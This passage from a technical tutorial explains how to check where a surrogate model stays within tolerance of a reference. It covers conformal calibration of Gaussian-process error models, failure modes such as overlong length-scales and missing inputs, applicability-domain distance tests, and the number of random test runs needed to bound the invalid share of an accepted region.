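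for each. With $q$ again the 90th smallest score, the interval for the discrepancy is $\mu(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$, and the engineer accepts the surrogate wherever

$$|\mu(x)| + q\,\sigma(x) \le \xi.$$

This is the margin rule with β taken from data instead of from the normal distribution. If the error model's standard deviations are right, $q$ will be close to 1.64. A value of 3.3 would suggest that the standard deviations are about half as large as they should be.

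Ninety-nine fresh runs are more than many engineers can afford. Jaber and colleagues avoid a separate calibration set by adapting the jackknife+, a conformal method that leaves out one run at a time. They apply it to surrogates that are themselves Gaussian processes, but it would work equally well on an error model. For each run $i$, they refit the Gaussian process without it, predict the missing result, and divide the error by the refitted model's standard deviation to get a score $R_i$. At a new input $x$, each refitted model then gives a lower and an upper limit,

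$$\mu_{-i}(x) \pm R_i\,\sigma_{-i}(x).$$

The final interval runs from a low quantile of the lower limits to a high quantile of the upper ones. A nominal 90% interval is guaranteed only 80% coverage, although in practice coverage is usually close to 90%. A more cautious version, called minmax, starts from the lowest and highest predictions of the refitted models. It guarantees the full 90% but gives wider intervals.

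Their industrial test comes from the French utility EDF. Deposits gradually clog the steam generators of pressurised-water nuclear reactors, and a chain of physics codes simulates the process from seven uncertain inputs. Jaber and colleagues trained surrogates on 800 simulations and tested them on 200, using three Matérn kernels of different smoothness. The smoothest gave the best predictions, with a score equivalent to an R² of 0.997. For the results below, the conformal scores use the square root of the standard deviation, one of three powers they tried. These are the results for the smoothest kernel, with the average interval width in brackets.

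| Target coverage | Gaussian process alone | Jackknife+ with Gaussian process | Minmax with Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.0% (1.63) | 85.5% (1.33) | 91.0% (1.73) |
| 95% | 88.5% (1.94) | 91.0% (1.77) | 95.5% (2.18) |
| 99% | 94.5% (2.56) | 96.0% (3.11) | 98.5% (3.50) |

The Gaussian process's intervals were too narrow at every level, although its predictions were excellent. The minmax version corrected this, and at the 90% level its intervals were only 6% wider. With the roughest kernel, the Gaussian process's intervals were too wide instead. Its 90% intervals covered 96% of the results and had an average width of 4.72. The minmax version reduced the width to 2.67, but coverage fell to 87%. With 200 test points, differences of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

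A validity map also needs intervals that are wide where the error is large. For the smoothest kernel at the 90% level, the rank correlation between width and actual error was 0.28 for the Gaussian process and 0.49 for its minmax version. A minmax method that did not use the standard deviation reached 0.61. The Gaussian process's standard deviation was therefore a fairly poor indicator of where this surrogate's error was large.

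Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, ran a broader comparison on six test functions, with 20 runs per input dimension and 100 repeats. The Gaussian process's 90% intervals covered 85% to 100% of test points, depending on the function, while the jackknife+ versions covered 87% to 90%. On the Branin function, where the Gaussian process intervals covered every test point, the jackknife+ intervals were half as wide.

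Most acquisition functions need a probability of invalidity, which an interval at a fixed level does not give. Pion and Vazquez propose keeping the Gaussian process's mean and standard deviation but replacing the normal distribution with one whose spread and tails fit the leave-one-out errors. The engineer can then calculate the probability of invalidity as before, with the fitted cumulative distribution in place of $\Phi$.

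With their recommended setting, the 90% intervals covered between 89% and 94% of test points. The method has no conformal guarantee because it relies on the fitted distribution being suitable, but it is probably the more practical choice for an engineer who wants to keep using the quantile rule.

### Bounding false acceptances directly

Coverage is only indirectly related to how often a rule accepts inputs that are out of tolerance, which is what the engineer wants to limit. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces coverage with any bounded loss that never decreases as a rule becomes more lenient. For validation, the loss can be 1 when the rule accepts an out-of-tolerance input and 0 otherwise.

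The engineer takes the quantile rule and uses $n$ fresh random runs to choose its risk level α. Let $k(\alpha)$ be the number of those runs that the rule accepts although the surrogate is out of tolerance. To keep the chance of a false acceptance at a new input below a limit $\eta$, the engineer raises α as far as possible while

$$\frac{k(\alpha)+1}{n+1} \le \eta.$$

With 99 runs and a limit of 5%, the rule may make at most four false acceptances. The engineer sorts the out-of-tolerance runs by their probability of invalidity and sets α just below the fifth smallest. If that run's probability is 22%, α can be almost 22%. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible result at the new input.

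The limit holds even if the error model's probabilities are badly wrong. A poor error model gives low probabilities to some invalid inputs, which lowers α and shrinks the accepted region. Strict limits need many runs, however. With a limit of 1%, the engineer can't accept anything with fewer than 99 runs, and with exactly 99 the rule must not make any false acceptances.

The limit applies to invalid accepted inputs as a share of all inputs, not of the accepted region. If the rule accepts half of all inputs, a 5% limit allows a tenth of the accepted region to be invalid. Precision, the valid share of the accepted region, is harder to control this way because it can rise or fall as α increases. Testing the finished region on new runs is a simpler way to check precision.

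### Why adaptive runs break the guarantee

All these guarantees require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration runs and the new input would not change their joint distribution. Jaber and colleagues explain that any training point could have been the test point, and vice versa. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this condition. Adaptive sampling violates it because each location depends on earlier results and most runs lie near the validity boundary.

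Suppose a surrogate is wrong by 1 °C over 80% of its domain and by 20 °C over almost all of the rest, with a narrow transition in between. About 20 of 99 random runs would have an error of 20 °C, so the 90th smallest residual would be 20 °C and the interval would be wide enough. Now suppose an adaptive method with a tolerance of 5 °C places 95 of its 99 runs in the transition, where errors are between 4 °C and 6 °C. The 90th smallest residual is then at most 6 °C, and the interval covers only about 80% of new inputs.

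Pion and Vazquez suggest reweighting the errors when the runs do not follow the intended distribution. This requires knowing how likely each location was to be chosen, but a method that always picks the highest-scoring candidate does not draw locations at random.

The safest remedy is to keep a random calibration set that is not used to choose runs or fit the model. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026), which uses conformal scores to choose training examples for a classifier, warns that active learning makes the calibration data and the model dependent on each other. It sets aside audit data that it uses neither to select examples nor to choose the model. Doing the same for a surrogate means dividing a small budget between runs that locate the boundary and runs that support the guarantee.

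Tuning a kernel on the calibration runs also breaks exchangeability, though usually less severely. On a difficult function with six inputs, Pion and Vazquez found that coverage matched the target on average when they tuned the kernel on separate data. Coverage was worse when they tuned it on the calibration runs, especially if there were few of them. Beyond about 20 runs per input, the difference almost disappeared.

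### Adding a test of data support

Exchangeability also fails when the surrogate meets conditions that the calibration runs did not include. Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, address this case by combining an error estimate for each input with a check on whether the data can support it. Their method, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimates the error at a new input as

$$\hat{E}(x) = \bar{E}(x) + g(x).$$

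Here $\bar{E}(x)$ is the known error at the nearest data point, or the average over several nearby points. The correction $g(x)$ is a high quantile, usually the 95th percentile, of how much larger the error could be at the new input. It depends on the input's distance and direction from those points and on how densely the data surround it. To learn the correction, the method divides the data into clusters, retrains the surrogate without each cluster in turn, and measures how its error grows on the omitted cluster.

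The support check compares the new input's position relative to the data with the positions used in this training. The input fails if this difference is larger than 95% of the differences among the training cases. An engineer could accept the surrogate only where $\hat{E}(x) \le \xi$ and the input passes.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional function and three physical problems, aiming for error estimates that exceed the true error 95% of the time.

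| Problem | Coverage, split conformal | Coverage, GeoQ | Share of inputs passing the check | GeoQ coverage among those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forrester function | 49% | 80% | 58% | 100% |
| Chaotic wave equation | 84% | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| Weather forecasting | 92% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Shock-driven fluid mixing | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The benefit is clearest on the Forrester function, where Nguyen and colleagues trained the surrogate on the middle half of the input range and tested it on the whole range. Split conformal prediction covered 49% of the test points, roughly what we would expect if its constant-width intervals were wide enough inside the training range and far too narrow outside it. GeoQ's estimate covered every point that passed the check but only about 53% of those that failed, so the check correctly identified where the estimate was unreliable.

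The check was less useful on the other problems. In weather forecasting, every input passed, although coverage was 90% instead of the target 95%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the criterion as empirical, and passing it does not guarantee the target coverage. Their method also needs far more data than a test bench usually provides. The Forrester surrogate used 1,200 training points for a single input variable, and the fluid-mixing problem used 1,000 simulations.

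## How Gaussian-process uncertainty goes wrong

The quantile rule assumes that the error model's standard deviation, σ(x), is correct. That standard deviation depends on a kernel and a noise model, which the analyst chose and then fitted to a small number of runs. If either is wrong, σ(x) can be too small where the surrogate is out of tolerance, and the rule will accept the surrogate there. Some of these faults also raise the error model's own estimate of its mistakes, which warns the engineer, but others make the error model look better than it is.

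### Length-scales that are too long

Suppose an engineer runs the motor at 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 rpm and measures a discrepancy of 1 °C each time. The tolerance and the prior standard deviation are both 5 °C, and the noise standard deviation is 0.5 °C. Four equal readings suggest a flat curve, so they are about seven times as likely under a length-scale of 3,000 rpm as under one of 1,000 rpm. Maximum likelihood therefore favours the longer length-scale, which changes the result at the untested speed of 4,000 rpm.

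| Length-scale (thousand rpm) | Predicted discrepancy (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) | Probability of invalidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 11% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | practically zero |

If the true discrepancy has a narrow peak of 8 °C near 4,000 rpm, the engineer will accept the surrogate there with near certainty. An adaptive method will not find the peak either, because its misclassification score at that speed is also almost zero. Leaving out one reading at a time will not reveal the peak, since the other three readings predict the omitted one well.

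A more useful check is to halve the length-scale, refit the model and compare the two accepted regions. Any part that disappears was accepted because of the length-scale rather than nearby runs, so the next run should go there.

Averaging over length-scales gives limited protection. If the analyst considers length-scales of 1 and 3 equally plausible before seeing the data, the averaged probability of invalidity at 4,000 rpm is about 1.3%, still low enough to pass most rules. An upper limit on the length-scale, based on the narrowest feature the physics could produce, gives stronger protection.

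Priors do not always limit how long a length-scale can be. Lämmle and colleagues (2024) scale every input to run from 0 to 1 and give the length-scales half-Cauchy priors with a scale of 2. Half of that prior's probability lies on length-scales more than twice as wide as the domain, so it does little to prevent them from being too long. They chose it to let the model ignore irrelevant inputs, since an input with a very long length-scale has almost no effect on the prediction.

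Fitting can also select the wrong explanation for scattered readings. The scatter might come from a rapidly varying discrepancy with little noise or from a nearly flat one with a lot of noise. The likelihood often has a separate peak for each explanation, and an optimiser climbs whichever peak is closer to its starting point. The flat explanation is more dangerous because it averages away large discrepancies and gives a small σ. Lämmle and colleagues start the optimiser from five random points and keep the best result. Restarts find the higher peak, but with few readings that peak may still be the wrong one. Repeated readings at the same input distinguish the two explanations more reliably, because differences between those readings can only be noise.

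### Error surfaces that are smooth in one place and rough in another

Most kernels are stationary, so they assume the same variability everywhere. This assumption fails for a damped oscillator, whose output swings widely at first and then settles to an almost flat line. In *Active Learning via Heteroskedastic Rational Kriging*, Wang and Joseph (2025) fitted an ordinary Gaussian process to eight points from such an oscillator. Its 95% intervals were about as wide on the flat side as on the oscillating side, and a rule that samples where σ is largest put the ninth point on the flat side.

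The same thing happens to an error model. Suppose the discrepancy has a standard deviation of 1 °C in one half of the domain and 7 °C in the other. A stationary model fitted to both halves will estimate about 5 °C. Suppose also that, at one input in each half, the predicted discrepancy is zero and nearby runs have reduced the standard deviation to 40% of its prior value. With a tolerance of 5 °C, the model gives both inputs a 1.2% probability of invalidity. The correct probability is 7.4% in the high-variance half and practically zero in the low-variance half. At a risk level of 5%, the engineer would wrongly accept the input in the high-variance half.

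Wang and Joseph's remedy is to let the size of the variation change across the domain:

$$d(x) = m + \tau(x)\,Z(x).$$

Here $m$ is a constant, $Z$ is a stationary Gaussian process with a variance of 1, and $\tau(x)$ is larger where the function varies more. The method estimates $\tau$ from the data using one more coefficient than there are runs, under constraints that keep the fit stable. On the oscillator, the intervals narrowed towards the flat side. With designs of 10 to 40 points, the predictions and intervals were consistently better than those of a similar model without this adjustment.

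This method changes the height of the variation but not its length-scale. If the discrepancy varies faster in one region but is no larger there, an analyst could use a warped Gaussian process, which stretches the input space, or a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes in layers. Wang and Joseph report that their own method predicts about as well as other non-stationary models or better, and runs orders of magnitude faster. When each test takes an hour, the number of runs is more of a problem for an engineer than computing time, because a flexible model fitted to 30 readings can easily treat noise as a change in roughness.

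Physical knowledge can reduce how much has to be estimated from the data. *Active Learning with Adaptive Non-Stationary Kernel for Continuous-Fidelity Surrogate Models* (Boutelet and Sung, 2025) models the error of finite-element simulations, which divide an object into a mesh of small cells. Under standard assumptions, numerical analysis shows that this error shrinks at least as fast as the square of the cell size. The paper's kernel includes this rate, so halving the cell size divides the error's prior standard deviation by four. An engineer whose surrogate is a simulation on a coarse mesh could use the same kernel.

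### Jumps

The output of a random forest changes in steps, so its discrepancy does too. Suppose the discrepancy is −1 °C just below 4,000 rpm and 9 °C just above, and the nearest runs are at 3,500 and 4,500 rpm. A straight line between the two readings reaches the 5 °C tolerance at 4,100 rpm, so a smooth error model would predict that the surrogate is within tolerance over a strip of roughly 100 rpm where it is wrong by 9 °C. The discrepancy also never equals 5 °C near the jump, so there is no boundary there in the usual sense of a point where the discrepancy equals the tolerance.

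In *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026) describe this problem for simulators that switch abruptly between two kinds of behaviour. They replace the Gaussian process with a support vector machine, a classifier that learns only which side of the boundary each run is on, and they spread new runs along the estimated boundary. In their tests, which had no measurement noise, this method often needed fewer runs than other active-learning methods.

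However, the weak results of the tree-based classifier that Lämmle and colleagues tested suggest that a classifier is a poor default. Switching to one makes sense only if there is evidence of jumps, such as large residuals with opposite signs on either side of a line, or a fitted length-scale that keeps shrinking as runs accumulate.

A tree-based surrogate may allow a simpler solution. If the reference is smooth, the jumps are all in the surrogate's output, which the engineer can calculate anywhere with very little computation. The engineer can then fit a Gaussian process to the reference readings and subtract its prediction from the surrogate's output, so that the estimated discrepancy jumps in the right places. However, the reference output usually varies much more than the discrepancy, so this approach may need more runs.

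### Noise that varies or swamps the tolerance

Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.5 °C at low load and 3 °C at high load, with equal numbers of runs at each. A model with constant noise will estimate about 2.2 °C for both. With four readings at one high-load input, it then gives the discrepancy a standard deviation of 1.1 °C, when the correct figure is 1.5 °C. If the readings average 3 °C and the tolerance is 5 °C, the model gives a probability of invalidity of about 3% instead of 9% (ignoring the prior, which matters little here). At low load the model overestimates the noise, so the engineer rejects inputs unnecessarily.

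A few repeated readings at different loads will show whether the noise varies with load. If it does, the analyst can give each run its own noise variance in the matrix $K+\sigma_e^2 I$, or fit a second Gaussian process to the noise. Lämmle and colleagues also suggest transforming the observed discrepancies to make their noise more even, but they did not test any of these remedies. They name two transformations, Box–Cox and Yeo–Johnson. Box–Cox works only for positive numbers, so a signed discrepancy would need Yeo–Johnson. The analyst would also have to apply the same transformation to both edges of the tolerance.

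Even constant noise causes problems if it is large compared with the tolerance. Lämmle and colleagues tested this on the two-input Styblinski–Tang function, with about 44% of the domain valid, and repeated the validation 25 times at each of five noise levels. Across these levels, the noise-to-signal ratio (the noise variance divided by the square of the function's average value) rose from 0.1% to 50%, and the noise standard deviation rose from 8.7% to 196% of the tolerance.

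The final F1-score fell from 0.95 to 0.58, slightly below the 0.61 obtained by accepting the surrogate everywhere. To estimate the discrepancy at a single input with a standard error of at most a quarter of the tolerance, an engineer would need about 60 readings at the highest noise level and only one at the lowest.

The predicted misclassification rate rose as the F1-score fell. It tracked this decline because the simulated noise was normal with constant variance, as the error model assumes. The experiment does not show that the predicted rate would also rise if the kernel were wrong. In the example with four equal readings, the predicted rate would be close to zero.

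Before taking most of the measurements, an engineer can repeat a few readings to estimate the noise and compare it with the tolerance. If the noise is too large, using a better sensor or averaging readings will help more than a better acquisition function.

### Many inputs

In the trained-model benchmark, precision was lower with eight inputs than with two, although the number of runs rose from 120 to 480. The extra runs were too few to cover the larger domain as densely. If each input ranges from 0 to 1, a typical point has a run within about 0.05 with two inputs, but its nearest run is at least 0.4 away with eight. With a length-scale of 0.5, the nearest run alone would reduce σ to 10% of its prior value with two inputs, but only to about 70% with eight.

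With many input variables, most of the domain is far from any run, so a prior standard deviation that is too small can lead the quantile rule to accept most of the domain on very little evidence. The analyst can check for this by comparing σ with the prior standard deviation at a large random sample of input points. If the two are nearly equal at most points, the runs provide little information about most of the domain.

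More inputs also mean more length-scales to estimate. Lämmle and colleagues add together five kernels, ranging from very smooth to jagged. In preliminary tests, this worked better than a single kernel but was harder to train. If each kernel has its own length-scale for every input, a model with eight inputs has 40 length-scales to estimate from only 80 runs in its first fit.

Sparse approximations make Gaussian processes practical for large data sets but add no information when runs are scarce. The time needed to fit an ordinary Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, which is manageable for a few hundred runs but becomes an obstacle for tens of thousands. A sparse Gaussian process summarises the data with a smaller set of representative points. Lämmle and colleagues used 500 such points for their nine-input data set, and had to replace the five kernels with one to keep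 the computation manageable.

Lämmle and colleagues leave scaling to more inputs as an open problem. They suggest using the fact that real data often vary in only a few directions. An engineer can do part of this by hand, leaving out inputs that physics or a sensitivity study shows are unimportant.

### Inputs missing from the model

Leaving out an input that matters can be worse than including too many. Suppose a motor-temperature surrogate ignores the air temperature, and each extra degree of air temperature makes its output another 0.3 °C too low. The laboratory is always at 20 °C, where the discrepancy is −1 °C. On a 40 °C day, the discrepancy is −7 °C, which exceeds a tolerance of 5 °C. As the engineer adds runs in that laboratory, the error model will keep predicting −1 °C with less and less uncertainty.

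If the air temperature had varied during the tests, the error model would have treated its effect as noise and averaged it out. The result would describe the surrogate at average temperature and would be of little use for driving in a heatwave.

The residuals may reveal the missing variable. *Machine learning meets mechanistic modelling for accurate prediction of experimental activation energies* (2020) used a Gaussian process to predict the energy barriers of chemical reactions. Many of the reactions with errors above 2 kilocalories per mole involved methoxide, a small negatively charged ion. The paper attributes this partly to the way its calculations represent the solvent, which works poorly for such ions. For a motor, an engineer could plot the residuals against each variable the laboratory recorded but the model does not use, such as air temperature, date and the motor's serial number.

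A variable that never changed during the tests cannot show up in such a plot. The engineer has to either vary it deliberately or use the surrogate only under the conditions in the laboratory.

### Checking the calibration of the error model

The basic check compares each reading with a prediction made without it. Write $\mu_{-i}$ and $\sigma_{-i}$ for the mean and standard deviation of the error model when run $i$ is left out. The standardised residual is

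$$z_i = \frac{y_i-\mu_{-i}(x_i)}{\sqrt{\sigma_{-i}^2(x_i)+\sigma_e^2}} = \frac{[C^{-1}y]_i}{\sqrt{[C^{-1}]_{ii}}}, \qquad C = K+\sigma_e^2 I.$$

The second form holds for a zero prior mean and fixed kernel parameters, and it avoids refitting the model for every run. If the model is well calibrated, the squares of these residuals average about 1, and about 90% of the residuals lie between −1.64 and 1.64. The fraction of residuals in this range is the leave-one-out coverage of the 90% interval. An average square of 2.25 would mean that the typical error is 1.5 times as large as the model predicts.

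The denominator includes measurement noise because each reading contains it. This makes errors in σ hard to detect when the noise is large. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 3 °C and the model gives σ as 0.5 °C when it should be 1.5 °C. The normalized squared residuals would average about 1.2. With 20 independent runs, this average exceeds 1.57 in 5% of cases even for a perfectly calibrated model, so 1.2 would not look suspicious. Averaging several readings at each test input makes the check more sensitive.

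Leave-one-out residuals also test the model only at the existing spacing between runs. After adaptive sampling, most runs are clustered near the validity boundary, so predicting one from the others is easier than predicting the discrepancy in a gap. Leaving out whole clusters of runs gives a harder and more realistic test.

Intervals that are too narrow in one region and too wide in another can still have the right overall coverage. Suppose an engineer checks the 90% intervals on 100 runs, half from a rough part of the domain and half from a smooth part. If the intervals contain the results of 40 of the 50 runs in the rough part and all 50 in the smooth part, the overall coverage is the expected 90%. But a well-calibrated model would miss 10 or more of 50 runs only about 2% of the time, so the intervals in the rough part are probably too narrow.

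Walker and Hanebeck, in *Multi-Scale Uncertainty Calibration Testing for Bayesian Neural Networks Using Ball Trees*, automate this kind of regional check. They repeatedly split the test points in two until the groups reach a minimum size. They then test every group, large or small, for instance by counting how many readings fall inside the predicted intervals. They demonstrate the method on neural networks, but the tests need only a predicted distribution, so they also work for a Gaussian process.

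Small groups of readings locate a problem more precisely but are less likely to detect it. With 20 readings and a 90% interval, a calibrated model has about a 4% chance of five or more misses. If the true coverage is only 75%, this happens about 59% of the time. With 100 readings, a similar test would detect the fault about 99% of the time. These calculations assume independent errors, but neighbouring runs tend to miss together. An engineer who tests 20 regions at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

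If the intervals are too narrow everywhere, the analyst can multiply σ by a constant to recalibrate the model. In the example with rough and smooth parts, a single constant based on overall coverage would be 1 and change nothing. Separate constants for each region would help if each region has enough runs, but a better kernel is usually preferable because it also improves the choice of later runs. A constant estimated from the existing runs is unreliable in any region those runs do not cover.

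### Distance and density tests

Outside the sampled range, the predicted discrepancy returns to the prior mean, so the engineer has only σ to judge whether the surrogate can be trusted. But σ depends on the fitted kernel, so it may be wrong for the same reason as the prediction. A separate test can measure how far a new input is from the existing runs. In the earlier example with runs at 2,000 and 3,000 rpm, a small prior standard deviation made the surrogate look safe at 7,000 rpm. That speed is 4,000 rpm from the nearest run, four times the gap between the two runs, so almost any distance test would reject it.

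Chemists call the region where a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026), in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, asked whether a distance test can also show where a model's stated uncertainty is unreliable. They used random forests to predict molecular properties, with conformal prediction intervals for numerical properties and calibrated probabilities for yes-or-no ones. They placed a new molecule outside the domain if its average distance to its three nearest neighbours in the training data was more than about 1.64 standard deviations above the typical value for training molecules.

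Stated uncertainty can fail on test molecules that differ from the training data, either because chemists studied them later or because they come from different structural clusters. In one set of compounds tested against the enzyme COX-2, intervals meant to cover 68% of measurements covered 69% in a random test group but only 61% in a group of unfamiliar structures. Coverage fell because the typical error was 26% larger in the second group, while the intervals were only 10% wider.

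The stated uncertainty was usually less reliable for molecules that the distance test placed outside the domain. This was true for 60% to 95% of the data sets on numerical properties, depending on how Hosni and colleagues measured reliability. For one group of 12 yes-or-no data sets, the range was 25% to 92%, and the difference was statistically significant for at most half of them on any one measure. A second group of 12 showed no significant differences, probably because very few molecules were outside the domain.

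In earth science, similar tests show where a map made by machine learning can be trusted. Meyer and Pebesma introduced the "area of applicability" in 2021. Their method scales the inputs, weights them by their importance to the model, and measures the distance from each new location to the nearest training point. A location is inside the area if this distance is within a limit, set as the largest such distance found during cross-validation, excluding outliers. *Estimation of local training data point densities* (Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues, 2025) also counts the training points within that limit, because a dozen nearby points support a prediction better than one does.

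They tested both measures on an artificial variable calculated from climate data for Europe, so they knew the true value at every location. They trained a random forest on 100 randomly placed samples. Cross-validation gave a root-mean-square error of 0.054, but the true error over the whole map was 0.101. Inside the area of applicability, which covered 90% of the map, the error was 0.044. These figures imply an error of about 0.29 in the remaining 10%, more than six times the error inside the area.

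The number of nearby points also predicted the error within the area better than the distance to the nearest point did. Curves fitted to cross-validation results explained 74% of the variation in the true error when they used the number of points and 57% when they used the distance. With clustered samples, the figures were 71% and 40%.

This is a favourable case, because the artificial variable depended only on the climate data and had no noise. Schumacher and colleagues expect a weaker relationship when important inputs are missing, since more nearby data would not correct the errors this causes. The limit also depends on the cross-validation. If the samples are clustered and the analyst leaves out random points, each omitted point has a close neighbour among the remaining samples, so the limit is very short and most of the map falls outside it. Schumacher and colleagues instead choose groups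 to leave out so that their distances from the remaining samples resemble those between the samples and the rest of the map.

Neither study used a Gaussian process, whose standard deviation already increases with distance from the data. Schumacher and colleagues compare their count with this standard deviation and say the two serve a similar purpose. A distance test therefore probably adds less to a Gaussian process than to a random forest. It is mainly useful as a safeguard when the fitted length-scale is too long or the prior standard deviation is too small.

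Relying on a model's calibrated uncertainty without a separate test is reasonable if the calibration has been checked on unfamiliar compounds. Hosni and colleagues' results suggest that checking it on familiar ones is not enough. *Confidently Uncertain* (2026), which predicts how quickly chemicals break down in soil, uses calibrated uncertainty instead of a similarity score, arguing that a similarity score would be harder to interpret and would have no statistical calibration. It also acknowledges that predictions for poorly represented compounds shrink towards the average of the training data.

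Distance tests can also be wrong. *Beyond Heuristics* (2026) notes that a model can predict a compound badly even when similar compounds are in its training data, for example when a small structural change has a large effect. It can also predict an unfamiliar compound well if it has learned the relevant mechanism. In the example with four equal readings, 4,000 rpm is closer to the existing runs than they are to one another, so a distance test would accept it and miss the 8 °C peak.

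When a surrogate's inputs are images or whole temperature fields, it is not obvious how to measure the distance between them. *Area of Applicability for Deep Learning* (Görgen, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) measures it between a neural network's internal representations of the inputs, and describes the extension to deep networks as an open research challenge.

Such checks are still uncommon even where safety depends on the predictions. *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* (2026) reviewed 155 studies of models that predict how drugs affect the heart's ion channels. Only 29 assessed the applicability domain in any way, and six quantified the uncertainty of their predictions.

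An engineer can require both that the probability of invalidity is at most α and that the input passes a distance or density test before accepting the surrogate there. The test can only shrink the accepted region, so it cannot add false acceptances, but it may reject inputs where the surrogate is accurate. With eight input variables and a few hundred runs, the runs are far apart, so a distance limit based on their spacing will be large and the test will exclude little inside the sampled range.

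## Testing an accepted region and presenting the evidence

An engineer can test an accepted region without trusting the error model that produced it. The engineer draws inputs at random from the region, runs the reference at each one and counts how often the surrogate is out of tolerance. This count gives a statistical upper bound on the fraction of the region that is invalid, whatever the kernel or acceptance rule. It can't show that every input in the region is valid, because that would require assumptions about how far the surrogate differs from the reference at untested inputs.

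### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a share $p$ of the accepted region is invalid. A random run then finds the surrogate within tolerance with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent runs all do so with probability $(1-p)^n$. The engineer wants a region this bad to pass with a probability of at most δ. Taking logarithms of $(1-p)^n \le \delta$, and dividing by $\ln(1-p)$, which is negative, gives

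$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If all $n$ runs are within tolerance, the engineer can state with confidence $1-\delta$ that less than a share $p$ of the region is invalid.

| Invalid share to rule out | Runs at 90% confidence | Runs at 95% confidence | Runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

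At 95% confidence, the number of test runs needed is close to $3/p$. This number does not depend on how many input variables the surrogate has, whereas the number of runs needed to build a good map grows quickly with each added variable. Still, 299 runs is more than Lämmle and colleagues used to build their four-input maps. An engineer who can spare only 30 test runs can rule out an invalid share of about 10%, and any stronger claim has to rely on the error model.

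With 95% confidence, the largest of the 299 absolute discrepancies in the test is at or above the 99th percentile for the region. If it is 3.8 °C, the engineer can state with the same confidence that the discrepancy is at most 3.8 °C on at least 99% of the region. The same test would therefore support later reducing the tolerance from 5 °C to 4 °C, as long as the region stays the same.

The test measures only false acceptances. To estimate recall, the engineer also has to run the reference at random inputs that the method rejected.

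### When some runs are out of tolerance

If $k$ of the $n$ runs are out of tolerance, the upper limit on the invalid share is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures when the invalid share is $p$. The resulting upper limit on $p$ is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. For one failure in 299 runs, it is about 1.6% at 95% confidence.

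A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects regions that meet the requirement. The table below shows four tests that each rule out an invalid share of 1% at 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if 0.2% is invalid | Chance of passing if 0.5% is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% | 39% |
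| 5 | 1,049 | 98% | 57% |

A region whose invalid share is half the permitted limit fails the 299-run test nearly four times in five. An engineer who has only 299 runs should therefore choose a risk level α strict enough to keep the region's invalid share far below the limit.

The engineer has to choose the number of permitted failures before the test. Suppose a team plans 299 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and continues to 473 runs because a 473-run test allows one. A region that is exactly 1% invalid would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

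### Why the runs that built the region cannot test it

Active learning may already have produced several hundred runs, with most of those in the accepted region within tolerance. Counting them as a test would be a serious mistake, because the method used them to choose that region. In the motor example, with a prior standard deviation of 5 °C, a measured discrepancy of 8 °C moves the predicted discrepancy at that speed to about 7.9 °C. This exceeds the 5 °C tolerance, so every acceptance rule excludes that speed. Because the method usually excludes the points where runs reveal failures, the runs left in the accepted region show almost no failures, however poor the map is elsewhere.

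The evenly spread runs at the start of active learning have the same defect, because the analyst also fitted the error model to them. In a handbook on models and simulations, NASA (2026) likewise recommends tuning a model on only part of the validation data and checking the result on the rest.

Adaptive runs also cluster near the suspected validity boundary, so they provide little evidence about false acceptances deep inside the region, where the error model is wrong despite low predicted uncertainty.

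### Sampling the conditions of use

The "share of the region" in these formulas depends on how the engineer draws the test inputs. Suppose the surrogate is out of tolerance at 0.2% of accepted low-load inputs and 10% of accepted high-load inputs, and each type makes up half of the accepted region. If the engineer spreads the test inputs evenly over the region, the surrogate will be out of tolerance at about 5.1% of them. If the inputs instead match the use of a commuter's car that spends 5% of its time at high load, the share is about 0.7%. For a delivery van that spends 40% of its time at high load, it is about 4.1%.

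A test on inputs typical of the commuter's car could therefore meet a 1% limit, but the result would not apply to the van. If errors at high load do more damage, a separate limit for high load is better than letting thousands of harmless low-load inputs dilute the failure rate.

The engineer can choose test inputs without any reference runs by sampling operating points from the expected distribution and keeping those the method accepts. If the method accepts 60% of the sampled points, about 500 samples provide 299 test points.

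Independence is harder to achieve. A magnet's temperature changes slowly, so readings taken one second apart on the same drive are nearly identical, and 1,000 of them may contain no more information than a few separate tests. One solution is to pick separate drives at random and take one reading from each.

The motors are also a sample. If all 299 runs use the same motor, they support a claim only about that motor. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of motors would fail a given test, the engineer needs 59 randomly chosen motors that all pass.

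### Concentrating on the doubtful part

Testing mostly where the error model is least certain, in order to save runs, can give a weaker result than random sampling. Suppose the margin, meaning inputs close to the edge of the accepted region, accounts for 10% of use and the core accounts for the other 90%. If the engineer splits 299 runs about equally between them and none fails, the core has had only about 150 runs, so almost 2% of it could still be invalid. The upper limit for the whole region is then about 1.8%, compared with 1% from an ordinary random sample of 299 runs. When every run passes and the engineer assumes nothing about where the failures are, no division of the runs gives a lower limit than one in proportion to use.

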